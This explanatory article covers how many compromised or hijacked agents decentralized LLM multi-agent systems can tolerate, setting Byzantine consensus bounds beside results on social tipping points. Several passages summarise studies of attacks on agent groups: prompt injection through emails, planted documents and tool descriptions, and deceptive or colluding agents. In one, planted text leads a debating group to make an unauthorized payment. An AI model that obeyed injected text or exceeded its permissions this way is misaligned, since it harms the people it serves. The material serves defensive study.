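# How many compromised agents can a decentralized AI system tolerate?

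## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to tolerate compromised members?

A language model agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that powers chatbots. The model reads instructions, documents and messages, and its output can trigger actions such as searching the web, editing a file, transferring money or messaging another agent. Developers often put several agents on one job. Many such groups have an orchestrator, a central program that hands out the work and collects the results, but a decentralized group does not. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which every agent has its own operator, model, memory and configuration, and no single party can see the whole job or force the others to behave.

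This arrangement removes the single point of failure, but the members must deal with a bad member themselves. Since about 1980, researchers in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages, have asked how many bad members a group can survive. Sociologists and physicists have asked something similar about people and their customs. A compromised agent no longer serves the group's purpose, whatever the reason. An honest agent tries to do its assigned part, though it may make mistakes. The total number of agents is n, and the number of compromised agents is f.

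### How an agent becomes compromised

*The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) describes four types of corruption, from weakest to strongest, each including the powers of the previous ones. A passive agent follows the protocol (the agreed rules for sending messages and deciding) but leaks what it sees. A crashed agent falls silent, for example because its server goes down or its operator stops paying the bill. The third type of agent drops some messages and lets others through. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including lying and coordinating with others. A protocol that survives a given number of Byzantine agents therefore also survives the same number of crashes. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a plan by messenger.

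Language model agents can also go wrong through error, without an attacker. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) describes an overconfident agent that gives its neighbors' correct answers low scores, discards them, and stays wrong even though its neighbors are reliable. A persistent fault like this makes an agent compromised, unlike an occasional mistake, and can affect the other agents in much the same way as a lie.

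Hijacking is the case specific to language models. A model takes in instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an outsider who controls some of the text can sometimes control the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on groups of agents that debate an answer, and lists several places where an attacker can insert text: the task description, a file or email body, a document planted in a database the agent searches, and the description of a tool the agent uses. The agent's operator may be well-meaning and not notice the attack.

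Finally, an agent may have a hostile operator and work for the attacker from the day it joins. Laws and colleagues allow for both this and hijacking in the middle of a job. They assume hostile agents can send any message, ignore a task or stall, but cannot forge messages from other agents and do not collude.

The value of f can also change. Many classical proofs assume a fixed limit on f, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the compromised share of a running system can grow when one hijacked agent's output hijacks the next, or when a tampered component takes effect in many agents.

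### Agreement, validity and termination

Suppose ten agents, each run by a different firm, must decide whether to approve a payment to a supplier they share. Each agent checks the invoice against its own records and sends the other nine its vote to approve or reject the payment. It waits for all of their votes, then approves the payment if at least six of the ten votes, including its own, are for approval.

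Nayak and Abraham (2019), in *What is Consensus?*, give the three conditions that a decision procedure has to meet:

- **Agreement:** no two honest agents decide on different values.
- **Validity:** if all honest agents start with the same value, that value is the decision.
- **Termination:** every honest agent eventually decides.

Termination is the easiest property to break here. If one agent crashes before it votes, the other nine wait forever for its vote. The supplier gets no answer, even if all nine were ready to pay.

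A single lying agent can break agreement. Suppose five of the nine honest agents want to approve and four want to reject. The compromised agent sends "approve" to some of them and "reject" to the rest. Sending different messages to different recipients in the same round is called equivocation. The agents that received "approve" count six approvals and release their share of the money. The others count five and refuse, so the group splits even though every honest agent followed the rule.

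It takes more compromised agents to break validity. Suppose all the honest agents want to pay. If five of the ten agents are compromised and vote to reject, the five honest approvals are one short of the number required, so every honest agent decides to reject a payment they all supported. To force through a payment that all the honest agents oppose, the attacker needs six compromised agents.

Under this one rule, an attacker needs to compromise 10% of the agents to stall or split the group, 50% to block a good payment, and 60% to push a bad one through. If the agents instead post their votes on a shared board that looks the same to everyone, and a missing vote counts as a rejection after a deadline, silence and equivocation stop working and the attacker needs at least five agents. But the board is itself a central component, as Laws and colleagues remark of such designs, and an attacker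 may attack it. Much of distributed computing is about achieving the board's effect using only messages.

Without a validity condition, a group could satisfy agreement and termination by always deciding the same preset value, as Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Validity of Consensus*. For example, ten agents that reject every invoice always agree and always reach a decision. It is less obvious what a useful validity condition should require. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from causing the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to formalize this because it would require defining a bad plan. They observed that under a majority vote, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. This reasoning is fair for generals but less reassuring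 for payments, where a five-to-four split may mean that four agents have spotted a forgery.

The condition also doesn't help if the forged invoice fools all ten agents. They approve it unanimously, and agreement, validity and termination all hold. Civit and colleagues describe a different condition, external validity, which requires the decision to pass a fixed test. In a blockchain, the test might be that nobody spends the same coin twice. For the ten agents, it could be that the invoice matches a signed purchase order. External validity protects the group only where someone can write such a test.

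### Three different quantities called a threshold

A **proven bound** is a mathematical guarantee that no attacker can break a protocol as long as f stays below the bound. *The threshold adversary* (2019) explains that the proof has to cover every possible attacker within the limit, including attackers nobody has thought of yet. The best-known bound is one third. Lamport and colleagues proved that when agents exchange ordinary unsigned messages, some protocol can tolerate the Byzantine agents if and only if they make up less than a third of the total. A group of ten can therefore tolerate three compromised agents with the right protocol, although the voting rule above failed with one.

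People who quote the bound for language model agents can easily forget that it guarantees only that a good algorithm exists, not that the agents are running one. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked LLM agents to agree on a number and found that they could fail even when well within the bound, because they were not running such an algorithm. A simple filter kept working beyond the bound, but the attackers pushed toward extreme values, which the filter is designed to remove. A cleverer attacker might have got past it.

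The **critical fraction**, which comes from a different tradition, is the smallest share of a group that can overturn an existing convention by acting as a committed minority. Members of a committed minority always promote the same alternative and never change their minds. Researchers often measure the critical fraction with a naming game, in which randomly paired players try to pick the same name for something and learn from the result. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) put it at about 25% for groups of people. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found values from 2% to 67% for groups of language model agents. In the payment example, the convention might be that nobody approves an invoice without a purchase order. If a large enough minority always approves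 such invoices, the other agents eventually do so too.

The 25% and one-third thresholds measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that real groups are a little more fragile than theory predicts. One third is a proven bound, which means that every attack on the protocol fails if the share of compromised agents is below it. The 25% figure is the critical fraction for one particular strategy, repeating the same word, and an attacker with a smarter strategy may need fewer agents. The thresholds also use different definitions of failure. When a committed minority wins completely, everyone ends up using the same name, which counts as success if the standard is agreement.

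A **measured loss** is the drop in a system's performance when an experimenter adds bad agents to it. It need not involve a tipping point. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) made one agent deceptive in a system of six LLM agents that combine their answers in layers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that scores how often a judge prefers the system's answers to a reference model's, the win rate fell from 49.2% to 37.9%, which eliminated the benefit of using several agents. On a reading comprehension test, the same kind of attack cut accuracy by 48.5%. Whether the system tolerates one deceptive agent in six depends on how much loss its owner will accept.

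| Quantity | Example | What the attackers could do | What counted as failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven bound | Fewer than 1/3 of all agents | Anything, including equivocation | Honest agents act on different orders, or ignore an honest commander's order | Lamport and colleagues |
| Critical fraction | About 25% of all members | Repeat one alternative name | More than half of the other members adopt that name | Centola and colleagues |
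| Measured loss | 11.3 points of win rate, with 1 of 6 agents (17%) deceptive | Give misleading answers | Any fall in the score | Wolf and colleagues |

### What the number depends on

All of these numbers depend on what the attackers can do. A single liar defeated the ten agents' voting rule only because it could equivocate. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) excluded equivocation, forged messages and suppressed messages from their experiments, so their results describe a weaker attacker than the one in the one-third theorem. Attackers' knowledge also matters. Anand and Pappas did not tell their hostile agents that the honest ones were using a filter. Abraham adds that an attacker who must choose in advance which agents to corrupt is weaker than one who can watch the discussion first.

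A group's tolerance also depends on the rule its honest agents follow. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) reports a test on multiple-choice questions in which one agent of three (33%) deliberately answered wrongly. Accuracy fell by 2.86 points in a system that had learned which agents should communicate, by 8.57 points in an ordinary debate, and by 10 points in two other designs. These figures are all multiples of one seventieth, which suggests the test may have had only 70 questions. If so, the gap between best and worst was five answers. According to Baronchelli's *The emergence of consensus* (2018), even a single committed agent can bring over the whole group in the Moran process, a simple theoretical model in which members of a population copy one another at random.

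How many compromised agents a group can tolerate also depends on how it combines its members' answers. Liu and colleagues had three of five debating agents (60%) collude on a wrong answer, while an orchestrator made the final decision. The colluders would have won every plain majority vote, but the final answer turned from right to wrong on 28.30% of the tasks that the group got right without an attack. Only 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer changed their answers during the debate. Because of the orchestrator, the groups were not fully decentralized, and most runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

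Which agents can talk to each other determines how much of the work passes through a compromised one. In the systems that Laws and colleagues attacked, a task travels from agent to agent. Each agent does part of it and chooses who gets the rest, and there is no vote. A compromised agent can therefore rewrite the task for every agent after it, whereas in a group of ten voters it would have only one vote. Under the most damaging attacks, a single hostile agent made every task fail, and it could raise the amount of text the system processed, and therefore the bill, by up to 7.7 times.

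Finally, the definition of failure can differ even between papers that use the same words. Berdoz and colleagues and Anand and Pappas both report rates of "valid consensus" among LLM agents that try to agree on a number. Anand and Pappas count consensus as valid if all honest agents end with the same number. Berdoz and colleagues also require that some honest agent proposed that number at the start, and they separately count timeouts, where the agents never finish. Most of the failures they report were timeouts rather than agreement on a corrupted value.

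A group can also be robust by one definition and fragile by another. When Liu and colleagues planted false documents in the agents' databases, debate reduced the attack's success rate to 74% of the rate against a single agent. But for many of the attacks, debate made it more likely that an agent would read or change something it had no permission to touch. In one case, the task allowed the agents only to update an address. The attacker used planted text to request a file that was off limits, and the group made an unauthorized payment, which the single agent did not do under the same attack.

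## How many faulty members can a classical protocol survive?

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) first proved the one-third bound for unsigned messages in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. They showed that a group of n agents can survive f Byzantine ones if and only if n is at least 3f + 1. Before then, engineers generally assumed that a group of three processors could tolerate one faulty member.

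The bound depends on what the agents know about their messages, mainly whether they can prove who wrote a message and whether they know how long it may take to arrive. It also depends on what conditions the group's decision must meet.

### Three agents cannot survive one traitor

Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to a commander sending one order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A group that can do this for one sender can repeat it with each member as the sender. If the payment agents sent their votes this way, every honest agent would hold the same list of ten votes, and the same counting rule would give them all the same result.

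The messages are unsigned. A lieutenant knows who handed him a message, but he has only that person's word for what somebody else said. With one commander and two lieutenants, three situations are possible:

- **Lieutenant 2 is the traitor.** The loyal commander orders an attack. Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal.
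- **Lieutenant 1 is the traitor.** The loyal commander orders a retreat. Lieutenant 1 tells Lieutenant 2 that the order was to attack. Lieutenant 2 must retreat.
- **The commander is the traitor.** He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Both lieutenants truthfully report what they heard.

Suppose the commander is a traitor who tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He would hear the same if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 2 were the traitor. He can't tell the two cases apart, and he must obey a loyal commander, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things when the commander is the traitor.

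The lieutenants could not expose the liar by talking for longer, even if they talked forever. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about this type of algorithm often go wrong, and they refer the reader to the 1980 paper for the rigorous proof. In that paper, Pease and colleagues construct the three situations together, round by round. What a loyal general sends in any round depends only on what he has received so far, so a traitor can always work out the next message that keeps up the deception. The treacherous commander keeps acting toward Lieutenant 1 like a loyal commander who ordered an attack, and toward Lieutenant 2 like one who ordered a retreat.

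The impossibility result for three generals extends to larger groups through a proof by contradiction. Suppose a protocol let nine generals survive three traitors. Three generals could then use it to survive one traitor, with each simulating three of the nine and passing messages for them as the protocol prescribes. If one real general is a traitor, at most three simulated generals misbehave, which the protocol can handle. The other six reach a common decision, and the two loyal generals adopt it. But three generals cannot survive one traitor, so the nine-general protocol cannot exist. The same argument rules out a protocol for n generals with f traitors whenever n is 3f or less, because the group can then be split into three blocks of at most f members each.

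### Four agents can

With a fourth general, the group can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, then obeys the majority of the three messages he has, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants. He treats a missing message as "retreat".

Suppose the commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2, and whatever Lieutenant 3 invents. Two of his three reports are "attack", so he attacks, and Lieutenant 2 does the same for the same reason.

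Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 but "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. All three lieutenants are loyal and relay what they heard, so each ends up with two reports for attack and one for retreat, and they all attack. The commander can determine what the lieutenants do by choosing which orders to send, but they will all do the same thing.

To tolerate more traitors, the lieutenants have to repeat the relaying. Each one passes on what he heard by acting as the commander in a smaller copy of the protocol that tolerates one traitor fewer. With f traitors, this takes f + 1 rounds, and Anand and Pappas cite a proof that exact agreement needs at least that many. The number of messages grows quickly. With ten generals and three traitors, one order takes 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 = 3,609 messages, and the ten payment agents would need ten times as many to exchange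 their votes.

### The same bound from overlapping quorums

Practical systems usually reach the one-third bound by counting replies. An agent can't wait for every reply, because the f compromised agents may never answer. With n = 10 agents and f = 3, it can be sure of getting only seven replies. A protocol can therefore require seven matching replies before it acts, and this number is called its quorum.

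Suppose one agent collects seven replies in favor of a payment and another collects seven against it. There are fourteen replies but only ten agents, so at least four agents replied to both. At most three of them are compromised, so at least one honest agent must have said "pay" to one colleague and "refuse" to the other. Honest agents don't do that, so the two quorums cannot both exist.

With nine agents and f = 3, the largest safe quorum to wait for is six. Two quorums of six may share only three agents, and all three may be Byzantine and have told each side what it wanted to hear. In general, two quorums of n − f agents share at least

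2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

agents. The overlap is certain to include an honest agent only if n − 2f is greater than f, which means n > 3f. Pease and colleagues used the same idea in their original proof: two sets that each contain more than (n + f)/2 of the agents have more than f members in common.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, turned this arithmetic into a protocol fast enough for everyday use. It runs copies of a service, called replicas, on 3f + 1 computers and makes the honest ones carry out the same requests in the same order. One replica, the primary, proposes the order, and the others are backups. With ten replicas and f = 3, a request goes through five steps:

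1. **Request.** A client sends the request to the primary.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a sequence number and sends its proposal to the nine backups. A backup rejects the proposal if it has already accepted a different request under that number from the same primary.
3. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts the proposal tells all the other replicas. A replica counts the request as prepared when it holds the proposal and matching messages from six backups.
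4. **Commit.** Each replica that has prepared the request announces this to the others. A replica executes the request once it has seven matching commit messages, including its own, and has executed every earlier request.
5. **Reply.** The client accepts a result when four replicas have sent it, since at least one of the four must be honest.

The prepare step stops a lying primary from assigning the same number to two requests. Each request would need support from seven replicas, so at least one honest replica would have to support both.

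The commit step protects a finished request when the primary changes. If a backup waits too long for a request to go through, it votes for a new primary, which must collect seven votes, including its own, before taking over. By the time any honest replica has executed a request, at least four honest replicas have prepared it. Any seven of the ten replicas include at least one of those four, and its vote carries proof of the request, so the new primary has to keep the same number for it. The primary role passes through the replicas in a fixed order, so compromised replicas can hold it at most three times in a row.

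Castro and Liskov built a file server this way, and it ran only 3% slower than the standard version without replicas. They point out that using more than 3f + 1 replicas for the same f slows the system without making it tolerate more faults.

The guarantee holds only if replicas are deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same state always gives the same result. Language model agents usually don't behave this way. Some ordinary services have a milder version of this problem because their results depend on a clock. For these services, Castro and Liskov have the primary collect proposed values from seven replicas, and every replica then computes the same result from those seven, such as the median.

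Replicas must also fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend giving replicas different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators, since an attacker who can break into one replica could otherwise break into all of them. The protocol doesn't keep data confidential, so a single compromised replica can leak everything it has access to.

### Crashes, signatures and message delays

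Many agents fail by falling silent rather than by lying. If every message arrives within a time limit that all the agents know, an agent that hears nothing by the deadline can conclude that the sender has failed. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) reports that a protocol in such a system can survive any number of crashes, so even if nine of ten agents crash, the last one can still decide.

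On a real network, a silent agent may only be slow. Dwork and colleagues study two forms of this uncertainty, which they call partial synchrony. Either message delays have a limit that the agents don't know, or the agents know the limit but it starts to hold only at some unknown time. If the group treats late agents as faulty and sets the deadline too short, it may soon treat every agent as faulty, and the protocol's guarantees don't cover the decisions of faulty agents. Castro and Liskov warn that treating late agents as faulty also lets an attacker get honest replicas expelled by slowing them down, which is usually easier than hijacking them.

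When agents don't know how long messages can take, a group can survive crashes only if fewer than half of its agents crash. Suppose a protocol for ten agents could survive five crashes. If five agents crash at the start, the other five must eventually decide on their own, to pay if they all want to pay and to refuse if they all want to refuse. Now suppose all ten agents work, but five want to pay, five want to refuse, and messages between the two camps are very slow. Each camp believes the other has crashed and decides by itself, so the group splits. To survive f crashes, n must therefore be at least 2f + 1. Quorum arithmetic gives the same answer, because two quorums need only one agent in common when nobody lies.

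Digital signatures make it harder for faulty members to lie. A signature is a code that only the sender can produce but anyone can check. The three-general proof no longer applies when orders are signed, because Lieutenant 2 cannot forge a loyal commander's signature on an order to retreat. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants will catch him when they compare the orders.

If the agents also know the message delays, one of them can broadcast a value reliably no matter how many of the others are compromised. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, explains the protocol that Dolev and Strong published in 1983. It starts with a simpler protocol that fails, in which a commander signs an order and sends it to his lieutenants, who forward it to one another in the next round. Anyone who has seen exactly one signed order obeys it, and anyone who has seen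 none, or more than one, follows a default. A compromised commander can defeat this protocol by staying silent at first and sending a signed order to one lieutenant at the end. That lieutenant obeys the order but has no time to show it to the others, who follow the default.

Dolev and Strong's solution is to require more signatures on orders that arrive later. Each agent signs an order before passing it on, and an order that arrives in round k counts only if k different agents have signed it, starting with the commander. The protocol runs for f + 1 rounds, so an order that arrives in the last round needs f + 1 signatures. Since at most f agents are faulty, at least one of those signatures comes from an honest agent, which sent the order to everyone when it signed. An honest agent that receives a valid order before the last round still has time to forward it. The honest agents therefore either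 all see the same single order or all see that the commander sent none or several.

Lamport and colleagues had published a very similar protocol the year before. As Decentralized Thoughts remarks, they do not seem to have said explicitly that agents must reject an order that arrives late with too few signatures. This rule makes the protocol depend on every agent knowing when each message arrived. A client who was offline cannot check those times afterward, so it cannot safely learn the result from the agents if half or more of them are compromised.

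Even with nine of ten agents compromised, reliable broadcast ensures that the honest agents hold the same list of votes, but not that the list reflects what honest agents want. Suppose five agents vote to pay, five vote to refuse, and all ten follow the protocol. If the refusers are the compromised ones, validity requires the group to pay, because every honest agent wants to. If the payers are the compromised ones, validity requires it to refuse. The votes look the same in both cases, so no protocol can always make the right choice. Guaranteeing that a unanimous honest preference wins therefore requires an honest majority, which means n is at least 2f + 1. An honest majority is also enough, since the agents can broadcast their votes with Dolev and Strong's protocol and follow the majority.

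This difference is easy to miss in summaries of the theory. For example, Dwork and colleagues' comparison table lists no limit on the number of Byzantine faults when messages are signed and delays are known, but the result requires a designated sender to have signed the agents' starting values.

Dolev and Strong's protocol is slow in large groups. With 50 of 101 agents compromised, it takes 51 rounds. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* presents protocols that tolerate the compromise of just under half of the agents. They finish in ten rounds on average, whatever the size of the group, if the attacker chooses which agents to compromise in advance. The average is 16 rounds if the attacker chooses them during the run.

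When message delays are unknown, signatures no longer increase the number of faulty agents a protocol can survive. Suppose nine agents are split into three groups of three. The first group is honest and wants to pay, the second is compromised, and the third is honest and wants to refuse. Messages between the two honest groups are slow. The compromised agents tell the payers they want to pay and tell the refusers they want to refuse, signing every message with their own valid signatures. To the payers, it looks as if the three refusers have crashed and everyone else wants to pay. A protocol that survives three failures has to let the payers decide without hearing from the refusers, so they pay. The refusers refuse for the same reason. The conflicting signatures would prove the fraud, but the honest groups can compare them only after both have acted. Dwork and colleagues conclude that tolerating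 f compromised agents requires at least 3f + 1 agents in total, with or without signatures, and they give protocols that work with exactly that many.

### No assumption about timing

The agents may not even be able to assume that delays will eventually settle down. For that case, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that every deterministic protocol, in which the agents make no random choices, might run forever, even if the only possible fault is a single crash.

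The proof begins by finding a set of starting votes from which the group could still decide either way. If all ten agents start with "refuse", the group must refuse, and if all start with "pay", it must pay. If the votes are switched from "refuse" to "pay" one agent at a time, at some point switching a single agent's vote must be able to change the outcome. But that agent might crash before sending anything. The others then cannot know its vote, so at least one of the two starting points leaves both outcomes open. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any such undecided state, some order of delivering the messages leads to another undecided state. An attacker who controls the delays can therefore keep the group undecided forever, even though every message eventually arrives.

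Such an unlucky sequence of events would rarely happen by chance, and there are two common ways around the problem. Castro and Liskov's protocol relies on timing only to ensure that requests eventually finish. Honest replicas never execute requests in different orders, however late the messages are. Requests finish as long as delays do not keep growing faster than the protocol's timeouts, which double after each failed change of primary.

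The other way is to use randomness. When agents remain undecided after a round, they toss a coin to choose the value they will support next. An attacker who doesn't know how the coin will land cannot arrange the messages to cancel its effect every time. The protocol could still run forever, but the probability of that is zero. If the agents can toss a shared coin that stays secret until the last moment, the average number of rounds can be small even in a large group. Randomness doesn't make lying less effective, so without timing assumptions a group still needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f Byzantine ones.

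### The cost of open-ended answers

Validity, as defined so far, applies only when all the honest agents start with the same value. If they disagree, the group may settle on something that only compromised agents proposed. This can't happen with two options, because if the honest agents disagree, each option has honest support. But with five possible suppliers, the honest agents might split between two good ones, and the group might choose the attacker's own company.

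A stricter rule requires the decision to be some honest agent's own proposal. Gil Neiger introduced this rule in 1994 as "strong consensus", and Fitzi and Garay published more efficient protocols for it in 2003. Under this rule, a group can tolerate fewer compromised agents as the number of options grows.

Suppose ten agents, up to two of them compromised, choose among five suppliers. Two agents propose each supplier, and all ten follow the protocol. The two that proposed the winning supplier could be the compromised ones, in which case no honest agent proposed it. Signatures and known delays can't help, because the compromised agents behave exactly as honest ones would. The same problem can arise whenever n agents, up to f of them compromised, can be divided into m groups of at most f, one for each of m options. Preventing it requires n to be greater than m × f.

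When message delays are known, this condition is also sufficient, provided that n is at least 3f + 1 or the messages are signed. The agents use one of the broadcast protocols to agree on a list of everyone's proposals, replacing any missing or invalid entry with a preset option. They then pick the most common proposal. With n entries spread over m options, that proposal appears at least n/m times, which is more than f, so at least one honest agent made it.

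With five options, a group of ten agents can survive one compromised member (10%), and a group of a hundred can survive 19 (19%). With twenty options, a group of ten cannot survive any, and a group of a hundred can survive only four (4%). Language model agents often answer with a paragraph, a plan or a piece of code, so there are far more possible answers than agents. In that case, the strict rule gives no guarantee against even one compromised member.

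A group can avoid this limit by accepting a weaker guarantee. It could decide only when at least f + 1 agents propose the same answer, which is four of the ten in the earlier examples. At least one honest agent must then have proposed any answer the group chooses, but if the agents all phrase their answers differently, the group may never decide anything. The group could also vote on a shortlist, which keeps m small but gives power to whoever writes the list. A fixed test, such as Civit and colleagues' external validity, allows open-ended answers because it checks the answer itself and doesn't require an honest agent to have proposed it.

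### Agreeing on a number

Numbers have an order, so a group can settle on a value between its honest members' proposals even if nobody proposed it. Often the agents don't need to settle on exactly the same number. If ten agents are estimating a fair price for a machine part, their final estimates may only need to be within a dollar of each other.

Lamport and colleagues showed that accepting approximate answers does not raise the one-third bound. Suppose three generals could survive one traitor if they only had to attack within ten minutes of each other. A commander could then send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose time is 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one whose time is 1:50 or later retreats. If his time is in between, he copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other has not decided either. Two loyal lieutenants' times are at most ten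 minutes apart, so one cannot have 1:10 or earlier while the other has 1:50 or later, and they always make the same decision. Three generals could therefore solve the original problem with one traitor, which is impossible.

Approximate agreement does allow a much simpler protocol. Anand and Pappas describe the method that Dolev and colleagues published in 1986 for groups of at least 3f + 1 agents. In each round, every agent sends its current value to all the others. Each agent then applies a trimming filter, which discards the f highest and f lowest values it received, and calculates its next value from the rest.

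Suppose seven honest agents estimate the price of the part at $100, $102, $103, $105, $106, $108 and $110. Three Byzantine agents report $0 to some of them and $1,000 to others. If each honest agent took a plain average of all ten values, those told $0 would get $73.40 and those told $1,000 would get $373.40.

With the trimming filter, an agent that received the low bids discards the three zeros and the three highest honest estimates. It keeps $100, $102, $103 and $105, which average $102.50. An agent that received the high bids keeps $105, $106, $108 and $110, which average $107.25. The gap between the honest agents' values has fallen from $10 to at most $4.75 in one round.

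Every value that survives the filter lies within the range of the honest estimates. A Byzantine value outside that range is always among the three lowest or three highest, so the filter removes it.

The honest agents' values also get closer each round. Whatever the Byzantine agents bid, at most three of the four values that an honest agent keeps can pull it away from another honest agent, each by no more than the current gap. The new gap is therefore at most three quarters of the old one. Starting from a gap of $10, the honest agents are certain to be within a dollar of each other after nine rounds. For other group sizes, each round shrinks the gap to at most f/(n − 2f) of its previous size. This fraction is less than one only if n > 3f, which is the same one-third bound.

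If one honest agent is removed, the attackers can keep the remaining six from ever agreeing. Suppose three of the six start at $100 and three at $110. The attackers send $0 to the first three, which discard the zeros and the three values of $110 and stay at $100. They send $1,000 to the other three, which discard those values and the three values of $100 and stay at $110. Both groups stay at their starting values for as long as the attackers repeat this, which they can do forever.

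Trimming limits the attackers' influence but does not remove it. In the ten-agent example, the attackers could send $0 to everyone. All seven honest agents would then agree on $102.50, although their own estimates average about $104.86. A seller could lose more than two dollars per part without anything looking wrong.

The bounds below assume that every agent can send messages directly to every other. They can be lower when agents hear only from their neighbors. The first column also states what the protocol has to achieve when the bound depends on it.

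| Assumptions | Bound | Largest f, n = 10 | Largest f, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only, known delays | f < n | 9 (90%) | 99 (99%) |
| Crashes only, unknown delays | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 4 (40%) | 49 (49%) |
| Byzantine agents, known delays, no signatures | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 3 (30%) | 33 (33%) |
| Byzantine agents, known delays, signatures; one agent broadcasts a value | f < n | 9 (90%) | 99 (99%) |
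| Byzantine agents, known delays, signatures; a unanimous honest preference must win | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 4 (40%) | 49 (49%) |
| Byzantine agents, unknown delays, with or without signatures | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 3 (30%) | 33 (33%) |
| Crashes only, no timing assumption, no randomness; must always finish | Impossible for f ≥ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Byzantine agents, no timing assumption, randomness | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 3 (30%) | 33 (33%) |
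| Byzantine agents, known delays, no signatures; an honest agent must have proposed the decision, 5 options | n > 5f | 1 (10%) | 19 (19%) |
| The same with 20 options | n > 20f | 0 | 4 (4%) |
| Byzantine agents, known delays, no signatures; approximate agreement on a number | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 3 (30%) | 33 (33%) |

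## How small a minority can overturn a human convention, and why can it be below one third?

A protocol protects a group because its members agree to follow it, but human groups rarely have one for their conventions. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes a convention as behavior whose value depends mostly on how many others adopt it. For example, it matters little which side of a crowded sidewalk people walk on, as long as they all pick the same one.

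Conventions can last a long time and then disappear quickly. China's Manchu government began trying to abolish footbinding in 1665, yet most women in the northern rural counties still had bound feet at the start of the 20th century. The practice then collapsed within about 30 years. Spanish writers preferred the spelling "sólo" (only) for almost a century before switching back to "solo" in the 2010s. Sociologists and physicists have tried to work out how many determined people it takes to start such a switch.

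### Two names and a committed minority

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a naming game with two names, A and B. Each member knows A, B or both. At each step, a random speaker says a name it knows to a random listener, choosing at random if it knows both. If the listener already knows that name, both keep only that name. Otherwise, the listener learns it and now knows both. Everyone starts with B except a committed minority that always says A and never learns B.

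A user of B needs at least two encounters to convert, one to learn A and another to drop B. If it meets another user of B in between, it will probably forget A. The minority has to win converts faster than these relapses undo its progress.

Let c be the committed share of the population. Among the other members, let a be the share of the population that knows only A, b the share that knows only B, and m the share that knows both, so that a + b + m + c = 1. In a very large well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone, the shares change at these rates:

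da/dt = −ab + m² + am + 1.5cm

db/dt = −ab + m² + bm − cb

In the second equation, the old convention, B, loses members when a convert (−ab) or a committed member (−cb) teaches them the new name. It regains them when members who know both names settle on B, either with each other (m²) or with someone who knows only B (bm). The first equation has the same structure, except that committed members only help A. Its last term is 1.5cm because members who know both names always drop B when a committed member speaks to them, and drop it half the time when they speak to a committed member.

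If c is small, the gains and losses balance while most people still use B. In a population of 100 with five committed members, the equations balance at about 89 members who know only B, five or six who know both and one converted to A. With nine committed members, about 74 still know only B. Once c passes 9.789%, no such balance is possible, and the only stable outcome is that everyone uses A. There is little warning of this change, since 65% of the population still knows only B when c is just below that threshold.

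Chance matters because real groups are finite. Committed members never switch, so a long enough run of lucky encounters will eventually convert everyone, even if the minority is tiny. Xie and colleagues found that below the critical point, the average wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. Doubling the population roughly squares the main factor in the waiting time, so a large group may keep its convention for longer than anyone could observe. Above the critical point, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the population, so doubling the population adds a fixed delay. In a group of 100, the change at the critical point is gradual. With nine committed members, just below that point, the simulated group had a substantial chance of being near either the old convention or full conversion.

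### The experiment behind the 25% figure

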